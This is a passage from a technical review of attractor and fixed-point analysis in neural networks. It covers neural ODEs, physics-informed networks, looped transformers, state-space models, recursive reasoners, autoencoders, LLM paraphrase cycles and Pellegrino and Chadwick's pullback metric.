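A designer can also give a neural ODE stable equilibria, as in the classifier with planted point attractors from the first section. One reason is robustness, since a flow that contracts towards an attractor shrinks small disturbances to its input. In the flow dx/dt = x − x³ with T = 10, moving the starting point from 0.1 to 0.15 changes the output by less than a ten-millionth, but moving it from 0.1 to −0.01 changes the output from almost 1 to almost −1. Making the attractors more stable does not move the boundary between their basins, so robustness also depends on how far the inputs are from that boundary.

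Contraction can also make a network look more robust than it is. At a starting value of 0.1, the slope of the output with respect to the input is only about 0.000002. An attacker who uses this slope to search for a damaging disturbance gets almost no signal, even though a shift of 0.11 flips the answer. A convincing test of such a network therefore has to include attacks that do not rely on slopes.

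### Fixed points in physics-informed networks

*On the Role of Fixed Points of Dynamical Systems* (Rohrhofer, Posch and colleagues, 2022) studies physics-informed neural networks, although Pellegrino and Chadwick cite it as their example of attractor research on neural ODEs. A physics-informed network approximates the solution of a known equation by taking a time t as input and returning an estimate y(t) of the state at that time. It represents the trajectory directly, whereas the network in a neural ODE gives the velocity and a solver finds the trajectory. A physics-informed network therefore has no state that moves from step to step, and the fixed points belong to the equation that the researchers chose.

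Those fixed points cause trouble during training. For the equation dy/dt = y − y³, training minimises the average of

(dy/dt − y + y³)²

over many sampled times, while the network also has to match a given starting value. The error is zero wherever y stays constant at −1, 0 or 1, whether or not the fixed point is stable. Suppose the start is 0.001 and the network predicts that y never changes. Its average error is only about 10⁻⁶, although the true solution reaches 0.999 by time 10. A network of finite size may not be able to approximate the true solution that closely, in which case the wrong answer has the lower error.

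Rohrhofer and colleagues confirmed that this happens. Networks given ten points from the true solution during only the first half of training learned the right trajectory, so they were large enough to represent it. For starting values very close to 0, networks without this help settled near the unstable point and reached an even lower error. Across six network designs and three starting values, training always succeeded for a simulated time span of 2.5 but at most 14% of the time for a span of 7.5.

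The same pattern appeared in a simulation of fluid flowing past a cylinder. The true flow sheds a regular series of vortices. A network that saw only half of the first cycle drifted towards a steady flow, which is an unstable fixed point of the fluid equations. This network's error on those equations was less than half that of a network trained on three full cycles.

Babic, Rohrhofer and Geiger (2025), in *Stabilizing PINNs*, tested the explanation by adding a training penalty that is large when the predicted state is almost constant and the equation's Jacobian there has eigenvalues with positive real parts. For y − y³, this penalises staying at 0 but not at −1 or 1. The penalty faded out halfway through training. In settings chosen because ordinary training struggled, it raised the number of successful runs on this equation from 2 out of 250 to all 250. On the van der Pol oscillator, a standard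 model of a self-sustaining rhythm, success rose from 0% to 100% for 20 random starts. On another oscillator with two stable points, it rose only from 30% to 70%.

This is good causal evidence that unstable fixed points trap the training of physics-informed networks. The trap is in weight space, where gradient descent moves, not in a space of states that the trained network passes through. The two papers therefore explain why training fails but provide no evidence that neural ODEs compute with attractors.

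### Fitting a neural ODE to neural activity

Researchers also use neural ODEs to model the brain. They fit the flow to reproduce recorded activity, then search the fitted model for fixed points. They can check this method on simulated neurons, whose true fixed points are known.

Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, simulated the spikes of ten neurons driven by chaotic systems with three variables. They fitted both neural ODEs and GRUs to the spikes. The neural ODEs with three state variables located seven of the eight true fixed points:

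| System | Fixed points found | Main error |
|---|---|---|
| Arneodo | 3 of 3 | None of note |
| Lorenz | 3 of 3 | Wrong behaviour near the central point |
| Rössler | 1 of 2 | Missed a point far from the data |

Both errors occurred where the simulated trajectories rarely or never went, so the data contained little information about the flow there. The table covers one representative model per system, so it does not show how often repeated fits would succeed.

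The number of fixed points did not show which models had recovered the true dynamics. GRUs with 10 or 25 units reproduced the activity well and had the same number of fixed points, but these fixed points attracted states along many directions that the true system lacked. Versteeg and colleagues measured such spurious features by calculating how much of the variation in a fitted model's states a linear function of the true states could explain. For the Arneodo system, the figure was 94% for the three-variable neural ODE but at most 69% for any GRU, however well it predicted the neurons' activity.

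Two features contributed to the neural ODE's advantage. The network that computes the velocity can be large even when the state has only three variables, whereas a GRU can become more flexible only by adding state variables. The neural ODE also adds a change to the previous state instead of predicting the next state from scratch. The advantage did not come from continuous time, since a version with discrete steps worked about as well.

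The readout, which turns the model's state into predicted firing rates, can also distort the dynamics. In *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023) simulated neurons whose firing was a nonlinear function of the state of the Arneodo system. A neural ODE with a linear readout found all three of the system's fixed points in roughly the right places but missed the rotation around the central one, an error that a plot of the fixed points' locations would not show.

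A readout can also ignore part of the state, so a model can contain activity that the real system lacks without making its predictions worse. In one test, Versteeg and colleagues gave models with linear readouts ten state variables, and about six of the dimensions had no effect on the predicted firing. Their model, ODIN, uses a nonlinear readout that is approximately injective, meaning that different states give different predictions. It recovered the rotation, and its states stayed close to the true ones even when it had more variables than the real system.

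They then fitted ODIN to recordings from the motor cortex of a monkey reaching around obstacles. With 10 state variables, ODIN predicted the activity of neurons left out of the fit better than a linear-readout model with 25. A recurrent model with 100 variables did better than both. Nobody knows the circuit's true fixed points, so it is impossible to tell from these scores which model has the right ones.

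ODIN also treats the recorded circuit as autonomous, although brain areas constantly receive input from one another. Letting a model infer those inputs creates another problem, which Versteeg and colleagues call dynamical misattribution in their *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*. Suppose the true circuit follows dx/dt = x − x³ + u, where u is an unrecorded input. A model with no internal dynamics, dx/dt = v, can reproduce any trajectory of the circuit exactly by inferring v = x − x³ + u. When v = 0, every state of that model is a fixed point, so an analyst would report a perfect line attractor even though the true circuit has only two stable states when u = 0.

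## Transformers, state-space models and autoencoders

Most of the networks in the previous sections apply one rule to one state over and over. Most current language models are transformers, which do not. A transformer keeps a record of every earlier token (a word or part of a word), so its memory grows as it reads, and each of its layers has its own weights. Before looking for attractors in such a model, an analyst has to say what repeats. Researchers use the word for four different loops:

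| What repeats | What the state is | Does the loop run in normal use? |
|---|---|---|
| The memory update of a state-space model, once per token | A fixed-size summary of the text so far | Yes, with a new input at each step |
| A block of layers in a looped transformer | The internal representation of every token | Yes, usually for a set number of passes |
| A whole language model that reads its own output | The text | Sometimes |
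| A map that the analyst chooses to repeat | Depends on the map | No |

An attractor of one loop is not necessarily an attractor of another. For example, a looped transformer's hidden state can settle at every token as the model reapplies its layers, while the text it generates repeats the same passage over and over.

### State-space models

A state-space model such as Mamba carries a fixed-size state along the text, as a recurrent network does, but each layer's update is linear in that state. For a single number in the state, it is

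h(t) = a(t) h(t−1) + b(t) x(t).

Here x is the layer's input. Mamba calculates a and b from the current input, and a always lies between 0 and 1.

If the same input arrives at every step, a, b and x are constant, and the only fixed point is

h* = bx / (1 − a).

The state's distance to this point is multiplied by a at every step. With a = 0.9 and bx = 0.2, the fixed point is 2, and after 100 steps a state that started at −10 and one that started at 10 are both within 0.001 of it. The next layer then receives a nearly constant input and also settles, as does each layer above it, so the model ends in the same state regardless of its earlier input.

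Such a layer therefore has no saddles and no boundaries between basins. It can't store a bit in the way the first section described, which requires two stable points under the same input. It can still remember the bit for a while. If a is 0.999 for ordinary words, about 90% of a stored value remains after 100 of them, but a single token with a = 0.05 erases nearly all of it. In general, what remains at step t of an input from step s is

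a(s+1) · a(s+2) · … · a(t) · b(s) x(s).

The stored context is thus a transient, and the tokens that follow control how long it lasts.

Setting the input to zero reveals little about this. The fixed point is then 0 in every such layer, trained or not, and the decay rates apply only to a run of blank inputs, which the model never reads. The text classifiers in an earlier section treated most words alike, so one set of decay rates described them fairly well, but Mamba's rates vary from token to token by design. An analyst can calculate these rates for a real text without searching for fixed points or linearising, although in the upper layers they also depend on what the lower layers have stored.

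This argument requires the whole state to contract, which doesn't happen in related models that use the delta rule. In those models, each token overwrites the value stored under one key and leaves the values under perpendicular keys unchanged. Under a constant input, one value settles and the others stay where they were, so the fixed points fill a subspace and the state still depends on the earlier text.

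### Looped transformers

An ordinary transformer applies each layer only once, and layer 6 may change a state that layer 5 would leave unchanged. A fixed point of a single layer is therefore like a frozen-time fixed point of a diffusion model, because the update rule changes before the state can settle.

A looped transformer runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one with 3.5 billion parameters, called Huginn. Two layers embed the text, a block of four layers runs 32 times on average during training, and two more layers predict the next token. The loop is

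s(i) = R(e, s(i−1)),

where R is the block, e is the embedded text and the starting state s(0) is random. Because e stays the same on every pass, the input really is constant, and a fixed-point analysis describes the loop as the model runs it.

Geiping and colleagues plotted the paths of selected tokens. Many settled at a fixed point. The state for the "3" in a maths problem about a 3-egg omelette followed an orbit, and the state for "wrong" in another prompt drifted steadily in one direction, which they call a slider. Different random starts produced the same kinds of path. They suggested that orbits might help with arithmetic and that a slider could be used to count passes, but the evidence for this is a few plotted examples.

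Orbits and sliders are rare. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) classified every token in a test set of maths problems. Without a system prompt, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens did not settle. With the long prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, the figure was 0.14%. These values depend on thresholds that Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the behaviour remained rare under other settings.

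They also compared four looped models by measuring how far each state was from the state after 128 passes. Huginn, Parcae and a looped conversion of Llama settled quickly, while Ouro kept drifting. Because the distance must be zero at pass 128, the evidence for settling is how early it falls. In the models that settle, the state still changes from layer to layer within each pass. It follows a closed loop, which looks like a fixed point only when sampled once per pass.

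One difference is that Ouro does not feed the embedded text back in on each pass. Blayney and colleagues explain part of the effect by splitting the update into a linear part and a remainder:

x(i+1) = A x(i) + B e + remainder.

Without the repeated input, A is the identity matrix and preserves every displacement. In three looped conversions of existing models, the largest eigenvalue of A had a magnitude between 0.45 and 0.52, so over many passes the linear part shrinks a displacement by roughly half or more per pass. This is only a partial explanation because the remainder can add or remove stability.

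Stronger evidence comes from a controlled experiment that replaced A with a single number in a small version of Parcae and trained the model with at most 16 passes. With the number set to 1, the state kept growing and the predictions got worse beyond 16 passes, while with 0.25 both remained steady. Stability therefore affects whether a model can run for more passes than it did in training. Getting worse with extra passes may be a common problem, since *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that performance typically peaks at a particular number of passes and then declines sharply.

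A loop may have a fixed point but never reach it. Suppose each pass multiplies the state's displacement from the fixed point by −1.2, so that the state jumps from side to side and moves further away. If the model moves only halfway to its next state, the factor becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × (−1.2) = −0.1, and the state settles quickly. *Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) uses this kind of damping, which changes the stability of the fixed points but not their location.

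A stable fixed point can also be useless. *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) points out that a loop that always converges is trivial to build, and that useful fixed points must vary with the input. *Spherical Fixed-Point Reasoners* (2026) gives an example by varying how strongly a Sudoku model feeds the puzzle back in. At the trained strength of 0.47, the state reached an attracting fixed point on 91% of puzzles. At 0.1, it did not converge. Above 0.7, it converged within a few passes to the same point from every starting state, but that point no longer solved the puzzle.

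### What happens before the loop settles

A looped model may have finished most of its computation by the time it settles on a good prediction. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) gave Huginn the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". The answer, Tokyo, was readable from the state by the second or third pass and remained so through all 16. Ouro discarded its intermediate answer at the end of each pass and recomputed it in the next. These readings depend on the decoding method. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) found that one method could decode number words from a Huginn state while another decoded unrelated words from the same state, with no smooth approach to the final prediction.

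Other measurements also suggest that Huginn's later passes add little. According to *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026), halving the number of passes raised its prediction error by only 0.0018 nats. Of the five configurations the paper compared, only Huginn's update shrank small disturbances. Tokens do not settle in reading order. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) counted a token as settled when its state changed by less than 2% per pass, and found a correlation of only 0.14 between a token's position and the pass at which it settled.

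An analyst who studies only the settled state of a looped transformer can miss the computation that led to it, a problem *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) calls tail blindness. Once the loop reaches a fixed point, its Jacobian and internal features are the same on every further pass, whatever happened earlier. The paper studied 64 looped transformers that all solved their tasks perfectly at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 100%, and measurements at the fixed point could not rank the models by that accuracy.

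Settling into an attractor also does not give a looped transformer a lasting memory of the text. The loop runs over depth, and *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that this kind of looping does not let a model track a changing situation indefinitely, because information still passes through a limited number of layers.

### Settling on a wrong answer

Puzzle answers are clearly right or wrong, so puzzles can be used to check whether a network that settles has settled on the correct answer. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) examines the hierarchical reasoning model, a small network that repeats one block and solves 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. In some failures, the network's state wandered or oscillated, while in others it converged to a fixed point with a wrong answer. In some successes, the state stayed near a wrong point for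 many passes and then suddenly jumped to the right one.

For one such puzzle, they started the model from many states on a plane through both points. States nearer the right point reached the correct answer in one or two passes, while those nearer the wrong point stayed there for many passes, and some never left. This intervention changed the output as an account with two competing regions predicts, at least on that plane. But the update is deterministic, so a state that leaves the wrong point by itself was never in its basin. For those starts, the wrong point behaves more like one of the ghosts from the section on finding fixed points, which slow the state without trapping it.

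Ren and Liu also ran the model on several versions of each puzzle with the digits relabelled, then took a vote over its answers. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. They interpret the gain as escape from wrong attractors, but voting over varied attempts helps many kinds of model, so the gain is weak evidence for that mechanism.

Correct answers are not always stable either. On very easy puzzles, with only one row or one cell missing, the model's answer stayed stable only about 75% of the time. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this.

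Many apparent failures are unfinished computations. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a related design, the tiny recursive model, for 512 passes instead of the usual 16. On 1,000 hard Sudokus, the share solved rose from 59.2% to 87.5% for the version with attention and from 74.4% to 91.9% for the version without it. The model's state typically settled after it solved a puzzle, but kept moving on puzzles it had not solved. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar contrast between 93 solved Sudokus and 107 failed ones.

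Wrong fixed points may therefore account for only a minority of failures, but they do occur. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) gives examples of all four combinations:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| State nearly stops | A Sudoku | Another Sudoku |
| State keeps repeating a cycle | A Light-Up puzzle, period 3 | A Tapa puzzle, period 7 |

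The wrong Sudoku grid has no repeated digits in any row, column or box, but the model has changed one of the digits it was given. Ren and Liu had suggested that wrong fixed points might be local minima of the number of repeated digits. By that measure, this grid is as good as the true solution.

Convergence is still, on average, a useful sign that an answer is correct, but it isn't proof. *Equilibrium Reasoners* (2026) reports a strong association between smaller changes per pass and lower prediction error. Its model reached 99.8% on Sudoku when it was restarted from several random states and answers were chosen by how well they converged.

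It is also harder than it looks to establish that a settled state is stable. At every state Krishna and colleagues tested, even after the puzzle was solved, a small disturbance in some direction grew on the next pass. For solved puzzles in the attention version, the largest growth was typically about 27-fold. This does not rule out an attractor, as a simple Jacobian shows:

J = [0.5, 10; 0, 0.5].

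One step turns a displacement of (0, 1) into (10, 0.5), about ten times as large. Because both eigenvalues are 0.5, the displacement eventually shrinks, and after 16 steps it is less than 0.005. In the attention version, disturbances of this kind grew about 28-fold, then fell to about a tenth of their original size within 16 passes. In the other version, they were still almost twice their original size after 16 passes, so its settled states may not be attractors.

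### Text fed back into the model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, treated a whole language model as the update. They asked eight models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, and so on for 15 rounds. In each round, they generated ten candidate paraphrases and kept the most probable. The model does not see the earlier rounds, so the state is the current text.

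The texts soon began to alternate between two similar groups of wordings. To measure this, Wang and colleagues calculated

τ = 1 − average difference between each text and the one two rounds earlier,

where a difference of 0 means identical texts. In English, τ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A text that stopped changing altogether would also score highly, but consecutive paraphrases differed more than alternate ones, as they should in a two-step cycle.

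The cycle persisted under random changes of prompt, higher sampling randomness and switching between four models. Editing 5% of the text after each round lowered τ from 0.77 to 0.73 with synonym replacements and to 0.62 with word swaps.

The period is two because the instructions require each paraphrase to differ from the text before it, which rules out a fixed point, but let the model return to the text before that. When Wang and colleagues also showed the model that earlier text and required the paraphrase to differ from both, the cycle grew to three steps, again the shortest the instructions allowed.

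The results give much less information about how a model chooses its words. A table that lists "in this way" and "in this manner" as each other's most likely replacement would produce the same alternation. The cycle also continued when the models took turns, so it can't depend on the internal states of any one model. It probably reflects preferences the models share, perhaps because they learned from similar text. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

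Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) describes an attractor in a looser sense. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked to each other with few instructions, they usually turned to consciousness, and then to mutual gratitude and spiritual themes. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and reported that it had not intentionally trained the model to do this.

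Such a conversation has no fixed point in the strict sense, because the transcript gets longer with every turn and only the theme recurs. This regularity in behaviour is real, but several mechanisms could produce it. If each reply were 5% warmer in tone than the message it answers, nobody would notice the change in a single reply, but the warmth would grow more than fourfold over 30 turns. A strong preference for spiritual topics could lead to the same ending, and the transcripts alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Researchers could measure how strongly the conversations tend to return to the theme by interrupting them with unrelated messages and counting how often it comes back. To find the mechanism, they would need to change the model's internal representations.

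### Loops that only the analyst runs

An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which compresses an image into a short code z, and a decoder D, which turns the code back into an image. In normal use, each runs once. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, instead repeated the map

f(z) = E(D(z)),

which decodes a code and encodes the result, until the code stopped changing. They propose that the attractors of this loop summarise what the network has stored in its weights.

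A perfect autoencoder would have no isolated attractors, because f would return the code of every image unchanged. Attractors appear because real autoencoders tend to pull codes slightly closer together. Short codes, penalties on large weights and noise during training all encourage this.

Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders on small images, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers. They started the loop from training images and compared each decoded attractor with the most similar training image. With codes of 2 to 16 numbers, the attractors closely resembled training images. With longer codes, the resemblance was weaker and the networks reconstructed new images better.

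They saw a similar change during the training of a single network. The network began with one attractor that looked like a training image, and later had many that did not. They describe the early stage as memorisation, but a network with only one attractor may have learned little more than a typical image, which would also resemble some training example.

They also ran the loop on the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, starting from 4,096 random codes. Combining a few of the resulting attractors reproduced test images from six datasets better than combining random directions. The attractors therefore contain information about images, although random directions are a weak baseline. A better baseline would be codes from a single pass of the loop, which would show whether running it to the end adds anything.

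In a third experiment, the path to the attractor helped identify images unlike the training data. When set to accept 95% of familiar images, the method wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of unfamiliar ones, depending on the dataset. A method based on distances to training examples wrongly accepted 35% to 100% and ranked images worse than chance on two of the four datasets. The paths are clearly informative, but the comparison probably overstates their advantage.

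None of these results shows that the attractors describe what the autoencoder does in a single pass. Networks that behave almost identically in one pass can have completely different attractors. For example, three autoencoders could compute f(z) = 0.98z, f(z) = z and f(z) = 1.02z. After one pass, as in normal use, their codes differ by at most 4% of the original. Over repeated passes, the first shrinks every code toward 0, with less than 2% left after 200 passes. The second leaves every code unchanged, and the third drives every code except 0 away from 0.

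Fumero and colleagues connect the attractors to a single pass with a bound on the reconstruction error. Leaving out the squares, it says that for an image x and its nearest attractor z*,

|x − D(E(x))| ≤ |x − D(z*)| + L |E(x) − z*|,

where L limits how fast the decoder's output can change. The bound is correct, but it holds for any code in place of z*, so it gives attractors no special role. A better test would be whether images with codes near an attractor come out more accurately than equally typical images with codes further away.

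The loop can still be a useful probe of the weights, since it may reveal properties that ordinary use does not. Fumero and colleagues suggest extending it to sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to split a language model's activity into readable features. Attractors found this way would be even less directly related to the language model's own computation, because the model runs neither the loop nor the autoencoder when it writes text.

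## Computation in transients and under changing input

Attractors describe where a network's state ends up. Pellegrino and Chadwick give three reasons why this may not be enough to explain what a network computes. Some networks never settle, such as those that receive a new input at every step. Others do essential computation before they settle. Even a complete list of fixed points does not determine the shape of the rest of the activity.

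### A transient that does the work

Two linear equations show how an attractor can miss the computation:

dx/dt = −x + 10y

dy/dt = −y.

The only fixed point is (0, 0), and every state converges to it. Starting from (0, 1), the solution is x = 10te^(−t) and y = e^(−t). As y decays, it drives x up to about 3.7 at time 1, and x then falls below 0.005 by time 10. A network with these dynamics that output x at time 1 would give about 3.7, although x is 0 at the only attractor.

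If the 10 becomes −10, the answer at time 1 is −3.7, and if it becomes 0, the answer is 0. All three systems have the same attractor and the same eigenvalues (−1, twice), so neither determines the answer. The full Jacobian does, because it contains the 10. In a linear system it gives the whole path exactly, but in a nonlinear network a large transient may carry the state well beyond the region where the linear approximation holds.

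The example also shows that fixed points do not determine the shape of the activity. At time 1, trajectories that started at (0, a), with a between −1 and 1, lie on a line segment from (−3.7, −0.37) to (3.7, 0.37), even though the attractor is a single point.

### Memory in changing activity

The same system can store the number a temporarily. An output that can detect a signal down to a tenth of the stored value could read a from y for about 2.3 units of time and from x for about 6.5. Raising the coupling from 10 to 100 extends the time for x only to about 9.1, because the exponential decay soon outweighs any fixed amplification.

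Park, Ságodi and Sokół (2023), in *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors*, call this fading memory. The term covers networks that pass activity along a chain of units and networks with random recurrent weights that all return to one resting state. They argue correctly that such a memory cannot work over arbitrarily long intervals, but a network that has to remember something for six units of time does not need a memory that lasts longer.

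According to *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly*, activity during a memory delay stays roughly constant in some animals and artificial networks and rises and falls in others. The case for constant activity in the prefrontal cortex is fairly strong. *Asynchronous firing and off states in working memory maintenance* cites evidence that errors are more likely on trials with weaker persistent firing, although this correlation does not exclude a contribution from changing activity.

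Park and colleagues focus mainly on learning. Gradient descent has to estimate how a small change in an early state would have altered a later error. In dx/dt = x − x³, a small displacement from a stable point shrinks to about two billionths of its size in ten units of time. The network still stores its bit perfectly, but gradient descent gets almost no signal about the events that set it. On a line attractor, a displacement along the line keeps its size, so the signal persists, but small changes to the weights destroy the line.

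Park and colleagues propose limit cycles as an alternative. A state on a limit cycle is like the hand of a clock. If an input moves the hand forward by 30 degrees, the hand stays 30 degrees ahead of where it would otherwise have been, so both the memory and the learning signal persist. Unlike a ring of fixed points, a limit cycle also survives small changes to the weights. A network of n units can contain up to n/2 independent cycles, which together form a higher-dimensional torus. Recurrent networks learned tasks with temporal structure better when training started from weights that produced such cycles than when it started from standard weights.

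Reading the stored value is harder, because the output has to know where an undisturbed hand would be. A second oscillator could serve as the reference. But if the two periods differ by 1%, the stored angle drifts by 3.6 degrees per cycle. Small weight changes can also couple the oscillators. If they have equal periods, a standard approximation for the angle φ between them is

dφ/dt = −K sin φ,

where K is the strength of the coupling. With K = 0.01, a small angle fades with a time constant of 100. This is the same kind of slow drift that affects an imperfect line attractor, so several oscillators together are less robust than each one alone.

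A continuous attractor's fragility depends on what training can change. Park and colleagues point out that each unit of the original LSTM contained a line attractor that no trainable weight could destroy. Ságodi and colleagues showed that in other networks, a slow manifold replaces a broken line attractor. Some networks therefore hold memories over finite times without continuous attractors, but the fine-tuning problem does not make this necessary.

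### How inputs limit the dimension of activity

Pellegrino and Chadwick start from the inputs instead of the attractors. They define m as how many numbers are needed to specify an entire input over time, which can differ from d, the number of input channels. A constant input (cos θ, sin θ) uses two channels, but the angle θ alone specifies it, so d = 2 and m = 1. A Morse code signal uses one channel, but the set of all possible messages has infinite m.

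Their main theorem limits the states of a network that always starts in the same state to a manifold of at most m + 1 dimensions, where m is the number of input parameters. The proof adds time and the input parameters to the state as extra coordinates. The enlarged system is autonomous and has a unique solution, so these m + 1 numbers determine the state, though different combinations may lead to the same one. If the starting state varies in q ways, the limit rises to m + q + 1. For noisy networks, the theorem applies to one fixed sequence of random inputs at a time.

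The argument assumes that the update is smooth but does not otherwise depend on the weights, so a random network and a trained one have the same limit. In a typical decision task, m is 2, so activity in three dimensions would be unremarkable even before training. Khona and Fiete warn that activity can stay within a few dimensions just because the inputs do, and this argument makes their warning precise.

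The theorem is of little use when m is large. Pellegrino and Chadwick list m as infinite for navigation, where an agent's velocity can change at every moment, so the theorem sets no limit there. For text, if each word enters as a vector of 50 numbers, a news description of 35 words has 1,750 input parameters. The limit is then 1,751, which exceeds the 256 dimensions of Aitken and colleagues' state space. Yet the activity of their three-class networks lay almost entirely in two dimensions. The trained weights and the statistics of the words must explain this, and the attractor account addresses both.

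The theorem also concerns finite times. Pellegrino and Chadwick note that the states a network approaches in the long run can have a different geometry. This can happen, for example, when a small change in input removes a fixed point, or when chaotic dynamics lead to a fractal attractor.

### The pullback metric

Because the dimension reveals so little about training, Pellegrino and Chadwick measure how the network stretches and compresses the manifold. Their tool is the pullback metric, which gives the distance the state moves when the time or an input parameter changes slightly. For a recurrent network

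dx/dt = Wφ(x) − x + Bu(t),

let f be the velocity of the state and let A be a matrix with one column per input parameter. Each column gives the change in the current state per unit change in that parameter. If the time changes by δt and the parameters change by δκ, the state moves by f δt + A δκ. The square of this distance depends on the matrix

G = [|f|², fᵀA; Aᵀf, AᵀA].

The first diagonal entry measures the effect of time, and the other diagonal entries measure the effects of the input parameters. The off-diagonal entries show how much these effects point in the same direction.

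The matrix A follows its own equation along the trajectory:

dA/dt = (Wφ′(x) − I)A + B du/dκ, with A(0) = 0.

The first term carries the effects of earlier inputs forward through the Jacobian at the current state, and the second adds the effect of the present input. This is also a linearisation, but around the path the network takes, so the state does not need to be near a fixed point.

For a minimal example, take dx/dt = −x + κ, with a constant input κ and a start at 0. The solution is x = κ(1 − e^(−t)), so f = κe^(−t) and A = 1 − e^(−t). With κ = 1, the two diagonal entries change as follows:

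| Time | Effect of time | Effect of the input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.00005 | 0.99 |

At first, the state does not depend on the input. By time 5, it has almost stopped moving, and its position depends only on the input. Pellegrino and Chadwick show the same change in a three-unit model of decision-making whose states settle on a line of fixed points.

The transient in the first example also shows up in the metric. If the parameter is the starting value a, the squared effect of a on the state is (100t² + 1)e^(−2t), which starts at 1, rises to 13.7 at t = 1 and then falls towards 0.

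### Ignoring an irrelevant input

Pellegrino and Chadwick applied the metric to a version of Mante and colleagues' context task. A network of 100 units received two noisy inputs, each with a fixed average strength, and had to output the sign of the relevant one at time 10.

In each context, the activity lies on a three-dimensional manifold, parameterized by the two input strengths and time. Early in the trial, the two inputs affected the state roughly equally. By the time of the answer, the irrelevant input had a much smaller effect and time had close to none. The manifold had become nearly one-dimensional, and it was most stretched near the boundary between the two answers. The direction in which the relevant input moved the state had also become more aligned with the main direction of the recurrent weights, while the irrelevant input's direction had become less aligned. These results agree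 with the selection-vector account and were obtained without expanding the dynamics around fixed points.

The near-zero effect of time means that the network had settled. In each context, its states ended on a plane of fixed points, with one point for each combination of input strengths. These planes exist only while the inputs are on. For example, if dx/dt = −x + κ, each value of the input κ has a single fixed point at x = κ. Together these points form a line, but the state returns to 0 when the input stops. Mante and colleagues' line attractors, however, keep the total after the evidence stops.

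An ordinary search with the inputs held constant would therefore have found the final states. The metric describes how the network reached them and when the irrelevant input lost its influence. In this task, it supplements the attractor account but does not test the claim that fixed points fail for networks that never settle.

To find out whether the network needs the compression, Pellegrino and Chadwick changed its training. One version kept the effects of the two inputs equal. In another, they first trained the recurrent weights only to make the squared effect of the relevant input 50 times as large as that of the irrelevant one, then froze those weights and trained the rest of the network on the task. The correct outputs are 1 and −1, and the table gives the mean squared error:

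| Network | Error |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.968 |
| Ordinary training | 0.001 |
| Trained with compression prevented | 0.239 |
| Recurrent weights left random, the rest trained | 0.234 |
| Recurrent weights trained only to compress, then the rest trained | 0.001 |

The network performed as well with compression as it did after ordinary training, and without compression it did no better than a network with random recurrent weights. This is good evidence that compression is an effective solution, but Pellegrino and Chadwick go further and call it necessary and sufficient. The penalty that prevented compression could have disrupted training in other ways, and the error in that condition varied widely (standard deviation 0.257). Pellegrino and Chadwick also describe the compression training as free of task information, but its target specifies which input is relevant in each context, which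 is a large part of the task.

The sideways pushes in Mante and colleagues' network also call for caution, because they suggest that a network can tolerate displacement by irrelevant evidence if the displacement does not affect the choice.

### Storing and recalling two angles

In a second task, the network received two angles in sequence and had to reproduce them in the same order after a delay. After the first angle, the possible states at any given moment formed a loop. After the second, they formed a torus, with one direction around it for each angle. The torus kept its shape during the delay. While reproducing each angle, the network compressed the torus along the direction of the other angle. It also rotated the torus so that the angle being reproduced was better aligned with the output weights.

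Pellegrino and Chadwick prove that any network of this type that performs the task perfectly must have such a torus. Two different pairs of angles require different outputs later, so they must correspond to different states. Between inputs, these states can move closer together but never merge, as in a neural ODE. Because the task requires the torus, finding one is not evidence for a particular mechanism. How the torus changes shape is more informative, because the proof does not determine it. With three angles, the torus has three dimensions.

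A third task required the network to compare two numbers. Both entered through the same input weights, but during the delay the network stored them along two perpendicular directions, with effects of similar size. When the answer was due, the metric had approximately the form

G = [1, −1; −1, 1].

This matrix gives a distance of zero if both numbers increase by 0.1, and a distance of 0.1 if only the first does. The state had kept the difference between the two numbers and lost any amount added to both, as it should after subtraction. The metric therefore reveals a subtraction step that a list of fixed points might not show.

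The method also works with recorded data. Pellegrino and Chadwick trained a one-layer state-space model to predict cursor movements from the brain activity of a person drawing lines. During a movement, increasing the line's length shifted the model's state in nearly the same direction as moving forward in time. This suggests that the activity follows a similar path for longer lines but moves along it faster.

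### Different networks with the same geometry

Pellegrino and Chadwick acknowledge that different networks can have the same metric. For example, two networks can both follow dx/dt = −x + κ but have a second coordinate, z, with dz/dt = −z in one and dz/dt = z in the other. If both start at z = 0, z stays there, and the networks have identical trajectories and metrics for every input. But a disturbance to z dies out in the first network and grows without limit in the second.

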